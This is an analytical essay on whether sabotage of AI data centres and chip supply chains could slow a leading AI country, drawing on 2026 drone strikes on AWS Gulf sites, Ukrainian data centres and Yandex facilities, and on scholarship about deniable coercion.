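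The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). No European country can therefore have more than about 540. But these counts can mislead, because one AI campus may hold more computing power than hundreds of ordinary data centres.

An attack that knocked out one of the largest AI data centers could seriously hurt its owner or main tenant, but it would hardly change the world's total AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch AI list of more than 60 of these sites that were operating or under construction in July 2026. Three were in China, and most of the rest were in the United States. Together, the sites represented about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or less than half a per cent each on average.

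That total has been doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the world adds the equivalent of an average site on Liang's list in less than two days. If the European Union had 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and sabotage somehow disabled all of it, about 16 days of growth would make up the loss. The new chips would not necessarily go to the companies that had lost theirs, and more recent Epoch AI figures suggest slightly slower growth. But even successful sabotage across the continent would reduce the global supply only slightly and temporarily.

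### How far could sabotage in Europe reach?

An attacker in Europe could still hit American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their machines are at sites in Europe. Those sites matter mostly for serving European customers. An attack on them could cost the companies money and damage their reputations, but it would stop a training run in the United States only if that run depended on a European site.

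Cutting cables across the Atlantic would have a similarly limited effect. European users might lose access to models hosted in America, or find them slower, and the companies running them would lose some income. The American sites would still have their chips, electricity and local network, and the companies could switch some of the machines that had served European users to training.

This could change if developers put more of their leading training sites abroad. As AI infrastructure expands, it may attract more adversaries who want to harm their rivals, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A campus in Europe that did a third of a developer's training would be a much more valuable target for a saboteur than one that answered a small share of its users' questions.

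Europe matters much more to chipmaking than to computing. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and German companies supply some of the machines' most specialised optics and lasers. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, depends on these machines. An interruption to this European supply could therefore slow the expansion of chip production on other continents.

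The effect would be delayed, however, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, and data centres their existing chips. A shortage of new machines would first delay new production lines and only later reduce the number of chips for sale, which would give the leaders time to respond. The shortage would also hurt every buyer of advanced chips, including countries the attacker wanted to keep as partners.

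A list of important European companies would overstate how much of the AI supply chain is physically in Europe, because it would include some production that a saboteur in Europe could not reach. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where it produces. It links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but finds only one of those activities on Swiss territory.

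### An illustrative delay

A simple example shows how physical damage would lead to lost time. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real developer.

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run on three equal sites, which is 270 site-days of work. An attack disables one site on the first day, and the developer never replaces it. The other two sites need 135 days to finish the run, so the model is ready 45 days late. If the country has a three-year lead over the attacker, 45 days is about 4 per cent of it.

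Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| What happens | Length of the run | Delay | Share of a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site lost on day 1, not replaced | 135 days | 45 days | 4.1% |
| One site lost after 45 days, not replaced | 112.5 days | 22.5 days | 2.1% |
| One site lost on day 1, replaced after 30 days | 100 days | 10 days | 0.9% |
| One site without power for 100 hours | about 91 days | 1.4 days | 0.1% |
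| All three sites stopped for 30 days | 120 days | 30 days | 2.7% |
| Two sites lost on day 1, not replaced | 270 days | 180 days | 16% |

All these figures assume that two sites work two-thirds as fast as three, that the developer loses no completed work and that it can reorganise the run immediately. In practice, reorganising the run might take days. If the run could not continue without the third site, a 100-hour blackout there would delay it by about four days instead of one and a half.

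The delay to the country would be smaller, since other developers would keep working. The affected developer could continue its research on smaller models or rent replacement machines. A large part of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Much of that capacity serves other customers, and some of it is in clusters too small for a leading training run, so the developer might have to pay a high price or wait. Even so, replacing the machines in a month seems more realistic than never replacing them.

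The damage would matter more under other assumptions. If AI systems were helping to build their successors, losing 45 days at the wrong moment could delay a whole series of later models. Fear of another attack might also lead developers to spread their work over more sites, spend more on guards and generators, or build more slowly, in which case a single strike would delay them for longer than the damage alone.

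The same 45-day delay would be about 12 per cent of a one-year lead and 2.5 per cent of a five-year lead. To erase a three-year lead, an attacker would need to cause about 24 such delays while its own work continued uninterrupted. The leader would adapt or retaliate long before then.

Sabotage by a state far behind in AI would also help countries closer to the front. Sberbank's estimates of Russia's lag imply that Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, so a 45-day delay would equal a quarter of China's gap. If Russia delayed American AI by sabotage, it would risk retaliation, while China would benefit more.

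## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026?

Three sets of attacks in 2026 provide real figures to compare with such estimates. Iran sent drones against Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, Russia struck data centres in Ukraine in September, and Ukraine hit Russian ones in October. The attacks are good evidence about damage and recovery. They provide very little evidence about deniability, because all were open acts of war and nobody needed an investigation to identify the attacker. Most of the sites provided ordinary cloud services, so only the attacks on Yandex give direct evidence about AI.

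### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and damaged another in Bahrain. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, citing AWS's notice to customers, writes that the strikes damaged the sites and disrupted their power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

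AWS had prepared for smaller disruptions, such as a fire or a local power failure. It divides its network into regions, each with several availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, far enough from the other zones that such an event should disable only one. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of either. This protection fails if an attacker damages several zones at once. The Iranian strikes exposed that limit, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

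On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore customer data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Data in all its Bahrain zones was also permanently lost, and engineers were still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports damage across multiple zones in Bahrain, so Martin's count of one damaged site there is probably too low.

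AWS said most customers had restarted their work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It has committed to replacing the damaged equipment but gave no recovery date and told clients to abandon the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon had not reopened the damaged sites after six months, so a developer that wanted to replace a lost site within 30 days, as in the invented training run, would have to find machines elsewhere.

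The attacks also affected a much larger AI project, Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile campus that American companies including OpenAI planned with the Emirati company G42. Iran had explicitly threatened the campus. Martin describes the project as reportedly under review, citing a Reuters story of 11 September in which unnamed sources said the UAE was revising its plan after the Iranian attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres.

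This is the only one of the three sets of attacks after which a government reportedly changed its plans for a leading AI site. But it is weak evidence that force can slow a rival's AI programme. Iran was fighting a war, and Martin does not report that it demanded any limit on AI. The revised plan could also lead to a better-protected campus, or the same chips might go to another country.

Iran's October threat against Gulf data centres and cables was more credible because Iran had already carried out such attacks in March. It could not have cited those strikes so easily if it had denied responsibility for them.

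### Russia and Ukraine exchange strikes

The table lists the main strikes on data centres in Russia and Ukraine in September and October 2026. Most of the dates and effects come from three reports by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza: the explainer on the Russian internet crisis, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) and *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households* (Nelon, 2026) cites Ukraine's digital ministry on the first attack. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) gives the Russian Defence Ministry's account. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) covers the strike on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

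| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Russia | Data centres and telecom sites in Kyiv | Internet disrupted for about 100,000 households | Nelon |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Site damaged; services continued from backup sites | Meduza |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down; several television channels interrupted | Meduza |
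| Announced 27 September | Russia | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Russia said it had disrupted military internet access | Xinhua |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Site shut down | Meduza |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out | Meduza |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir region | Site shut down | Meduza |
| Week of 12 October | Ukraine | Sberbank site under construction | — | Council on Foreign Relations |
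| By 23 October | Ukraine | VKontakte server farm | — | Euronews |

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, dates the intensified Russian strikes to mid-September. It thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks and hoped to weaken the country's economy, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The Russian Defence Ministry gave a narrower reason on 26 September, saying that the data centres handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. A day later it said the strikes had forced Ukrainian soldiers into an involuntary "digital detox".

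Both explanations may be right, because a commercial data centre can serve an army and a television channel from the same building. In the statements Xinhua and Meduza report, the ministry justifies the strikes but does not tell Ukraine what it could do to stop them.

The strikes on Datagroup and Cosmonova hit office buildings in the same city a day apart. Datagroup said it kept all its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova had to shut down. For keeping services running, having backup sites seems to have mattered at least as much as stopping the drones. Backup sites do not protect people, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the attack on Kyiv on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven.

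### Half of Yandex's data centres

Kyiv called its October strikes a response to Russia's. The Ukrainian strikes caused much wider disruption because so many Russian companies keep their data with Yandex. Russians could not order taxis, make payments or check their e-mail, and banks, shops and news sites also went down. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* describes disruption in other countries where Yandex operates.

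The Moscow Times reports that the sites hit in October, which it says belong to Yandex and Sberbank, account for roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure probably covers Yandex alone, because the newspaper links it to its own 12 October article about the Yandex strikes, and the Sberbank site was unfinished. It measures the total capacity of the sites Ukraine hit rather than the capacity destroyed, and at Kaluga only some of the modules failed.

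By 11 November most services were working again, but replacing the equipment will take longer. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that it would take about six months, while experts cited by Euronews think restoring the infrastructure could take months or years. As in the Gulf, services returned before the buildings were repaired because engineers moved them to machines that still worked.

Yandex permanently lost 2.84 per cent of the customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). That may amount to 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups, and said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

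Meduza gives the percentages as shares of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, but The Moscow Times gives them as shares of the data that the strikes affected. If Meduza is right, the share lost at the damaged sites was higher than 3 per cent, because the total includes data at sites that Ukraine did not hit.

The strikes also hurt the company's finances. On 29 October, Yandex withdrew its forecast that revenue would grow by about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). Yandex said it would not revise its development plans for its main businesses and would keep investing in new technology.

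### What happened to the supercomputers?

The three Yandex supercomputers matter most for AI because the company trains its language models on them. Five days after the third strike, Martin wrote that these machines were in the damaged data centres, that their Nvidia chips were hard to replace, and that the attacks would probably set Russian AI back.

On 26 October, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A headline on Udinmwen's article *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026), published almost three weeks later, still describes them as damaged.

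Yandex's account is more likely to be right, at least for most of the chips. The company has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but it would have had little reason to move ruined machines, and it said publicly that the machines would continue to train models. Russia seems to have lost computing time in the strikes rather than its scarce accelerators.

The length of the delay is uncertain. Two of the three supercomputers were at Sasovo, which shut down on 8 October. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that Yandex's statement of 26 October referred to the machines being "brought back online". By then the two from Sasovo had probably been idle for at least 18 days, and Yandex still had to install and test them. Even a two-month delay would be short compared with Russia's lag behind the leaders.

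The move was possible partly because the machines are small by current standards, with a few thousand accelerators between them, far fewer than a leading training run uses. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the machines also work independently and can be kept in different places. A developer could not pack up one of the largest AI campuses in 18 days, and few other sites would have enough electricity to run it.

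### Spare copies and spare machines

Amazon and Yandex had planned for failures, but not for several at once. Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, according to a BBC report that Meduza cites. Ukraine hit three sites in four days. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

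Companies don't prepare for such losses because they would have to leave a large share of their capacity idle. A company with six equal sites can use up to five-sixths of its total capacity and still survive the loss of one. To survive the loss of three, it has to leave half idle. That would be very expensive for an AI developer, because accelerators cost a great deal and newer models soon outperform them.

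Copies of data are far cheaper than spare machines. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, one fifty-thousandth of the data Yandex may have lost. A developer can easily keep copies of its models on several continents, so an attack on one site should almost never destroy a trained model, even if it destroys the machines that trained it.

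Cloud customers with backups also need servers to run them on. Yandex advised its customers to back up their data and rent servers from Russian competitors. AWS customers could move to regions outside the war. An AI developer that lost a very large site might have to wait months for enough accelerators to continue training its model, even if the model was safely stored elsewhere.

### Who bears the cost?

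On 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to classify attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons as force majeure, meaning events beyond its control for which it accepts no liability. The change lowers Yandex's costs from an attack without reducing the damage, and leaves customers to insure themselves, pay for backups or accept the risk.

Martin reports that insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive. An attack can raise premiums even at sites that were not attacked. For a campus worth $10 billion, each percentage point added to the annual premium rate would cost $100 million a year. The owner would pay this for as long as insurers thought another attack was likely, so threats can add to costs even if no attack follows.

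Cloud companies may also lose customers. Martin expects businesses to ask for assurances that the disruption will not happen again, and thinks none of the large American companies in the Gulf can reasonably give them. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the loss of the Amazon sites as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions.

These costs fall much more on the Gulf than on American AI. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. If some of that money goes to Ohio instead of Bahrain, Bahrain loses an industry, while the United States may lose little more than time and a convenient location. To slow the leading AI country, an attacker would have to make building difficult almost everywhere, or at least in the places with enough spare electricity.

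### Retaliation in kind

Ukraine's first strike on Yandex came 15 days after the Russian attacks that cut off 100,000 households. Ukraine had other reasons to hit Russian infrastructure, but its choice of target and its explanation suggest that the Russian attacks contributed to the decision. Russia had shown that it considered data centres legitimate targets, and Ukraine then hit data centres that mattered more to daily life in Russia than the Kyiv sites did to daily life in Ukraine.

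A state that is behind in AI may have few frontier AI sites to lose, but it still depends on data centres for payments, deliveries and government services. Russia's digital economy turned out to rely heavily on six sites run by one company. If such a state attacks a rival's data centres, retaliation could therefore disrupt these services as well as its AI programme, and their concentration may make it more vulnerable than the country it attacked.

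Neither side is known to have won a concession through these strikes. Martin thinks the attacks on Yandex will have minimal effect on the global AI race. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, suggested that they had reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

A campaign of sabotage in peacetime would probably do less damage than these strikes. Armed forces can send many drones in one night and return the next, while a network of hired recruits has to stay hidden and may not survive its first arrests. Its equipment may also fail, as apparently happened at Leipzig airport. The damage to Amazon and Yandex is therefore closer to the worst that a deniable campaign could do than to its usual result. Retaliation would also be a harder decision than it was for Ukraine, which was already at war and did not have to fear starting one.

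### Protecting data centres

Backups have worked better than any other protection in these cases. Yandex now applies backup rules by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, which should help customers who had not set them up. However, customers can still lose data added since the last backup, and those who must keep their data in one country may have few safe places to store copies. Backups also do not replace the computing capacity needed to train a model.

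Tom's Hardware reports that Yandex has opened availability zones at secret locations. Secrecy may work for a modest server building, but satellites can photograph the power lines, cooling equipment and years of construction that a large AI campus needs. Thousands of builders and suppliers would also know where it was. Splitting the same machines among many smaller sites would make each site a less valuable target, but training would depend more on the links between them.

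The UAE is considering underground data centres, which would protect chips from many drones. They would cost more to build, and their electricity, cooling and cables would still connect to the surface, where an attacker could damage them.

Governments can also defend sites directly. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said in September that military leaders had discussed protecting data centres, and that the authorities were guarding facilities and looking for "unconventional solutions". But he added that all infrastructure would remain at risk until the war ended. Air defences that guard a data centre cannot guard a power station or a block of flats somewhere else, and a site that covers several square miles needs many of them. Air defences also would not stop a saboteur who came in through the gate. Fences, guards and staff checks would be more useful against that threat.

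A United Nations adviser has argued that the drone strikes in Ukraine should make Europe rethink where it builds AI infrastructure, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026). Distance helps against short-range weapons, but it would help less against proxies, whom Russia has allegedly hired as far away as London. Developers also have a limited choice of sites, because they need land, fast connections and large amounts of electricity. Building in a safer place without enough power would also delay their work.

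## Can a state coerce others with attacks it denies?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres openly in 2026, when they were already at war. In peacetime an attacker has good reason to hide its role, since an open strike could start a war. But hiding makes it much harder to coerce a rival, because a government can't give in to an attacker's demands if it doesn't know who burned its substation or why.

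Russia's suspected sabotage campaign in Europe is the best recent test of whether a state can coerce others without admitting to its attacks. European governments had to decide whether to give in to attacks that Moscow denied. Although the campaign was not about AI, a country that leads in AI would face the same kind of decision.

### What coercion requires

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates coercion from brute force. A state can use brute force to take or destroy something whatever the victim decides, but coercion depends on the victim's choice. The victim must know who is threatening it and what they want, expect more harm if it refuses, and believe that the harm will stop if it complies. A state that denies its attacks weakens all four conditions.

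The victim needs some idea of who is behind an attack to judge how much more harm is likely, but it may not need a name. A family can pay a kidnapper it never identifies, because the ransom note contains instructions and the kidnapper has the hostage. But a broken cable comes with no note, and anyone could have written one that arrives later. The sponsoring state would have to prove that it controls the saboteurs, and any proof that convinces the victim is also evidence against that state.

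Compellence requires a more precise demand than deterrence. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that "do nothing" is simple, but "do something" has to specify what, where, how much and by when. The victim can wait if there is no deadline, and cannot comply if the deadline is too short. A fire at a data centre conveys none of these details. The owner's government might read it as a demand to stop training a model, lift sanctions or stop arming Ukraine, or as ordinary crime. Europeans can guess what attacks on Ukraine's suppliers mean because Russia openly objects to Western arms deliveries. Russia has made no comparable public demand about a rival's AI programme, so an unexplained attack could not convey one.

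Past attacks make a threat of more attacks believable, but a government that denies them cannot openly threaten another. It also has to be vague about the target. If it named a substation, the victim would guard it. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, published in War on the Rocks, explains that hackers have the same difficulty, because they may lose access to the system they plan to attack if they give a warning.

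The hardest part is probably making a believable promise to stop. A victim that gives way once may expect another demand, and Schelling thought that only a long record of keeping one's word could remove that fear. A state that denies its attacks cannot build such a record, because it cannot take credit for ending them. Ships also break cables by accident, so even if Russia promised to leave cables alone and kept its word, the next accident could make it look as if it had broken its promise. Hired criminals might also continue the attacks for their own reasons.

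Deterrence suffers less from the lack of a promise, because both sides can see the bargain working as long as the rival holds back and no attacks occur. But the rival still has to know what it must not do.

Even open threats usually fail. *When Do Threats Work?* cites studies in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the counting method. Stronger coercers of all nationalities achieved their compellent aims in 36 per cent of cases. A state that hides its identity and its demand would probably succeed less often.

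### Open secrets

These objections are strongest against an attack that nobody can trace, but many covert operations are traceable. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that historians and officials have confused whether others can see who is behind an operation with whether the sponsor admits it. A state can be the obvious culprit and still not admit it. They call this implausible deniability and think it was common even during the Cold War. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew Britain's covert operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s so well that he sent the people running them a Christmas card.

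A state can send a message with an attack it denies if others know it was responsible. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. Cormac and Aldrich interpret the raid as a warning to Iran that worked only because nobody believed the denials. They also describe British special forces raids on Indonesian positions in the 1960s, which failed to deter as intended because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

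Silence can also help both sides avoid a war. If the attacker admits nothing, the victim's government is under less public pressure to retaliate. Cormac and Aldrich cite the deaths of dozens of Russians who were fighting American-backed forces in Syria in February 2018. Moscow did not acknowledge them as its own, which helped defuse the crisis. In an alliance such as NATO, where members decide by consensus, doubt about who attacked gives reluctant governments a reason to wait.

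Denial may even make it easier for the target to give way. Schelling observed that states resist compellent threats partly because others would see them submit. He imagined an earthquake, rather than Fidel Castro, cutting off the water supply to the American base at Guantanamo. The Americans might then have left because the base was too expensive to run, without seeming to yield to anyone. Similarly, a government that privately knew why its cables kept breaking could change its policy and give the public another reason. This is the best argument for deniable coercion, and it depends on the government receiving a message that the public does not.

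Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, try to explain why a government would believe such a message. They studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, where each superpower could see much of what the other was doing in secret. They give three reasons, which O'Rourke (2017) sets out in *Article Review 76*. A covert intervention uses up resources the state cannot recover, risks a stronger response from the other side, and exposes leaders to trouble at home. A state that didn't care much about the outcome would avoid these losses and risks.

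O'Rourke, who studies covert regime change, accepts that states can signal in this way but doubts that the signal always indicates resolve. Covert action demands less of a state and carries less risk than open action on each of these counts, so a rival might conclude that the state lacks the resolve to do more. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In most of the covert cases, she argues, the US government did not think the stakes justified sending troops. She also asks how a target can tell that a secret operation is meant as a message.

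Her doubts apply with more force to Russia's proxies. Russia gives up little when it loses a recruit who costs a few hundred euros, and the Kremlin has little to fear from domestic opponents. Its attacks can therefore show resolve mainly through the risk of escalation, which varies widely. Burning down a shop risks little, while the failed drone attack at Leipzig/Halle, which involved military-grade explosives, risked much more and so was better evidence of resolve. It also led Germany to accuse Russia within a month. The attacks that best demonstrate resolve are likely to be the hardest to deny and the most likely to provoke a response.

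Cormac and Aldrich add that ambiguity can make Russia seem more powerful than it is, because Western commentators start to see Russian involvement everywhere. Every unexplained drone or blackout then helps Moscow without it having to do anything. But this reputation also makes it harder for Russia to promise convincingly that the attacks will end, since people would go on blaming it after it had stopped.

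An attacker's choice of how much to reveal therefore affects each condition differently:

| What the victim needs | Untraceable attack | Open secret | Denied attack with a private message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known sender | No | Usually | Yes, if the message is convincing |
| A clear demand | No | Only if the attacker's wishes are already public | Yes |
| A believable threat | Weak | Stronger after repeated attacks | Stronger, but a precise warning helps the defence |
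| A believable promise to stop | No | Weak | Possible, but others may still attack or cause accidents |
| A way to yield quietly | Nobody to yield to | Difficult, because the public suspects the reason | Yes, unless the message leaks |

### Fast, powerful or under control

Even when the target understands the message, coercion requires an attack of the right size at the right time. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* argues that secret operations rarely achieve this. The theory concerns subversion, in which an attacker secretly gets inside a system and turns it against its owner, as spies and hackers do. The attacker wants speed, intensity (severe effects or many targets) and control over the results, but improving one tends to make the others worse. Preparing quickly leads to mistakes, hitting more targets raises the risk of discovery, and careful control takes time. The Stuxnet virus,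 which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop.

Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, four of them by the GRU's Sandworm group. The most damaging was NotPetya in 2017, which the hackers prepared in about six months and spread through an update to popular accounting software. It cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 per cent and disabled perhaps 500,000 computers there, though the computer estimate comes from a single anonymous expert. But the hackers lost control of the virus, which reached 65 countries and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States later imposed sanctions and charged six GRU officers.

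The group spent twice as long on NotPetya's successor, BadRabbit, and added better controls. BadRabbit affected only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia. Maschmeyer considers turning Ukraine away from the European Union to be Russia's main goal, and neither operation achieved it. Analysts also disagreed about NotPetya's message. Some thought it was a warning to companies doing business in Ukraine, while others thought Russia wanted to weaken trust in public institutions.

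This is strong evidence that such operations are hard to manage, but weaker evidence that they cannot coerce. Ukraine regarded its ties with Europe as essential to its independence, and few threats of any kind would have made it give them up. A smaller demand might have had a better chance. Jason Healey, a cyber-conflict scholar, objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022) that Maschmeyer's assessment leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Halting a rival's training run would be both important and urgent. BadRabbit took a year to prepare, and an attack that took as long would come too late to stop a 90-day run.

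The trilemma fits arson less well than hacking. Hackers usually fail if the victim discovers them early, but a warehouse stays burned even if police arrest the arsonist a week later. Hired proxies can also act quickly because they don't have to break into a complex system undetected. But they still have to trade intensity against control. A shop fire is fairly predictable and changes little, while the parcels of July 2024 could have brought down an aircraft and killed people whom Russia had no known reason to attack.

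Other researchers reach similar conclusions about cyberattacks. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, compare cyber operations with the ordinary requirements of coercion and find that they have limited value on their own. They think such operations are better suited to wearing down an opponent or hampering its forces than to frightening it. War on the Rocks adds that most cyberattacks do modest damage that the victim can reverse, so a government may believe a threat and still ignore it.

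Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined cyber operations by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea and found that states often attempt coercion without a distinct threat or a clear demand. Russia and North Korea seemed the most likely to do so. The finding does not show that such attempts succeed. In another War on the Rocks article, the author accepts that "secrets cannot coerce" but argues that cyber coercion can still work under certain conditions.

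### What did Europe do?

The sabotage campaign in Europe implied an unusually clear demand, that governments stop supporting Ukraine. ICCT concluded that support for Ukraine was the most important factor in the choice of targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Poland, France, Germany and Britain, all prominent supporters, accounted for more than half of the incidents. *Russia is trying to bully Europe into abandoning Ukraine* (Beznosiuk and Dixon, 2026) also describes the campaign as an apparent attempt to deter further support. The same pattern would appear if Russia wanted only to destroy supplies on their way to the front, which would be brute force rather than coercion. But one of the targets burned was an IKEA store, which was not supplying arms to Ukraine, so at least some of the attacks were probably meant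 to frighten people.

If Russia wanted Europe to stop helping Ukraine, it failed. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre that tracks aid, found that European military aid in 2025 was about two-thirds higher than the average for 2022 to 2024. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine another €90 billion. The EU also kept adding sanctions. In its 19th package, in October 2025, it responded to suspected sabotage and spying by requiring Russian diplomats to give notice before travelling between member states, because such travel could support hostile intelligence work.

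Defence spending has risen too. In June 2025 NATO members raised their target from 2 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core defence. The war itself and pressure from Donald Trump explain most of that increase, but sabotage gave governments another argument for it.

Public opinion moved slightly in the direction Russia would want. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, about two-thirds of EU citizens supported paying for arms for Ukraine in 2022. About six in ten still did in the spring of 2025, after the worst year of attacks then on record. Sabotage may have contributed to the decline, but so may high prices and a long war with no end in sight.

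Attacks that frighten citizens do not necessarily frighten their government. Schelling made this point about the bombing of London in 1940, which caused Londoners pain and fear but was mainly a practical problem for Winston Churchill, because people arrived late for work. Most of the Russian-linked attacks have done far less harm than the Blitz, and ministers have treated them as a problem for the police.

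Officials have gone further and called the campaign a failure or even a mistake. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia resorts to violence to sow fear and confusion in the West* judged it unsuccessful but warned of the risk of miscalculation. Kohanets's *Russia’s Sabotage Campaign in Europe Is Strengthening Support for Ukraine* reports that a NATO official called it counterproductive and said it was strengthening support for Ukraine. Both institutions want Europeans to stay firm, so they would be unlikely to announce that intimidation was working.

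It is also harder to prove that sabotage strengthened support for Ukraine than that it failed to end that support. Aid and attacks could rise together because aid provokes attacks. S&P Global predicted that more European support for Ukraine would lead to more frequent and more costly sabotage. No one knows how much aid Europe would have given without the attacks, and a government that withheld a particular weapon out of fear would rarely admit it.

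The United States made the largest cut in Western support for Ukraine, almost ending new aid in 2025, though few of the suspected attacks took place there. The cut came after an election and matched Trump's views on the war, which suggests that domestic politics can help Russia far more than sabotage can.

### Belgium and the frozen assets

Belgium is the best candidate for an exception. Most of the roughly €210 billion in Russian state assets frozen in the EU is held by Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. In autumn 2025, while EU leaders debated using the money to back a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, people reported drones over Belgian airports and military bases. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, suspected a connection. In December the EU dropped the plan and chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

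*Europe's Strategic Trap* (2026), a study by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, considers other explanations for this case and examines whether Belgium changed its behaviour and whether the attacks ended. These are the right questions because coercion requires the victim to give way and the harm then to stop.

Belgium's opposition to the plan has other strong explanations. Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, had opposed it before most of the drone reports, mainly because he feared that Belgium would have to repay the money if Russia won in court. Some of the drones may not have existed, since many European sightings from that autumn lacked evidence. Russia also gained little, because the EU still promised Ukraine a loan and decided to keep the assets frozen indefinitely.

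Russia had also conveyed its wishes openly, by threatening legal action and retaliation. De Wever said Moscow had told him that he and Belgium would suffer for ever if the EU took the money. If intimidation did influence Belgium, the open threats conveyed the demand, and any drones made those threats feel more urgent. The demand was also closer to deterrence than to compellence, because Russia was asking Belgium to refuse something new and risky, not to reverse an existing policy.

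### If Russia wanted something else

Europe has not changed its policy, but this counts as a failure for Russia only if the sabotage was meant to change it. Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde show in *What constitutes successful covert action?* that people judge covert operations by competing standards. Russia may have had several aims, and the services that ran the attacks may not all have shared them.

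A state can make a policy it opposes more costly without stating a demand or admitting to an attack. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) describes the attacks as individually small but collectively intended to make supporting Ukraine more expensive. Russia has had some success at this. For example, Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure after three men attacked a railway. The UAE reportedly reconsidered its plans for a large AI campus after Iranian attacks, although no Iranian demand about AI is known.

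Not all of these costs help Russia, though. Money spent on better guards and spare cables may make later attacks less effective. If governments pay for security by increasing their defence budgets rather than by cutting aid to Ukraine, Russia faces a stronger opponent.

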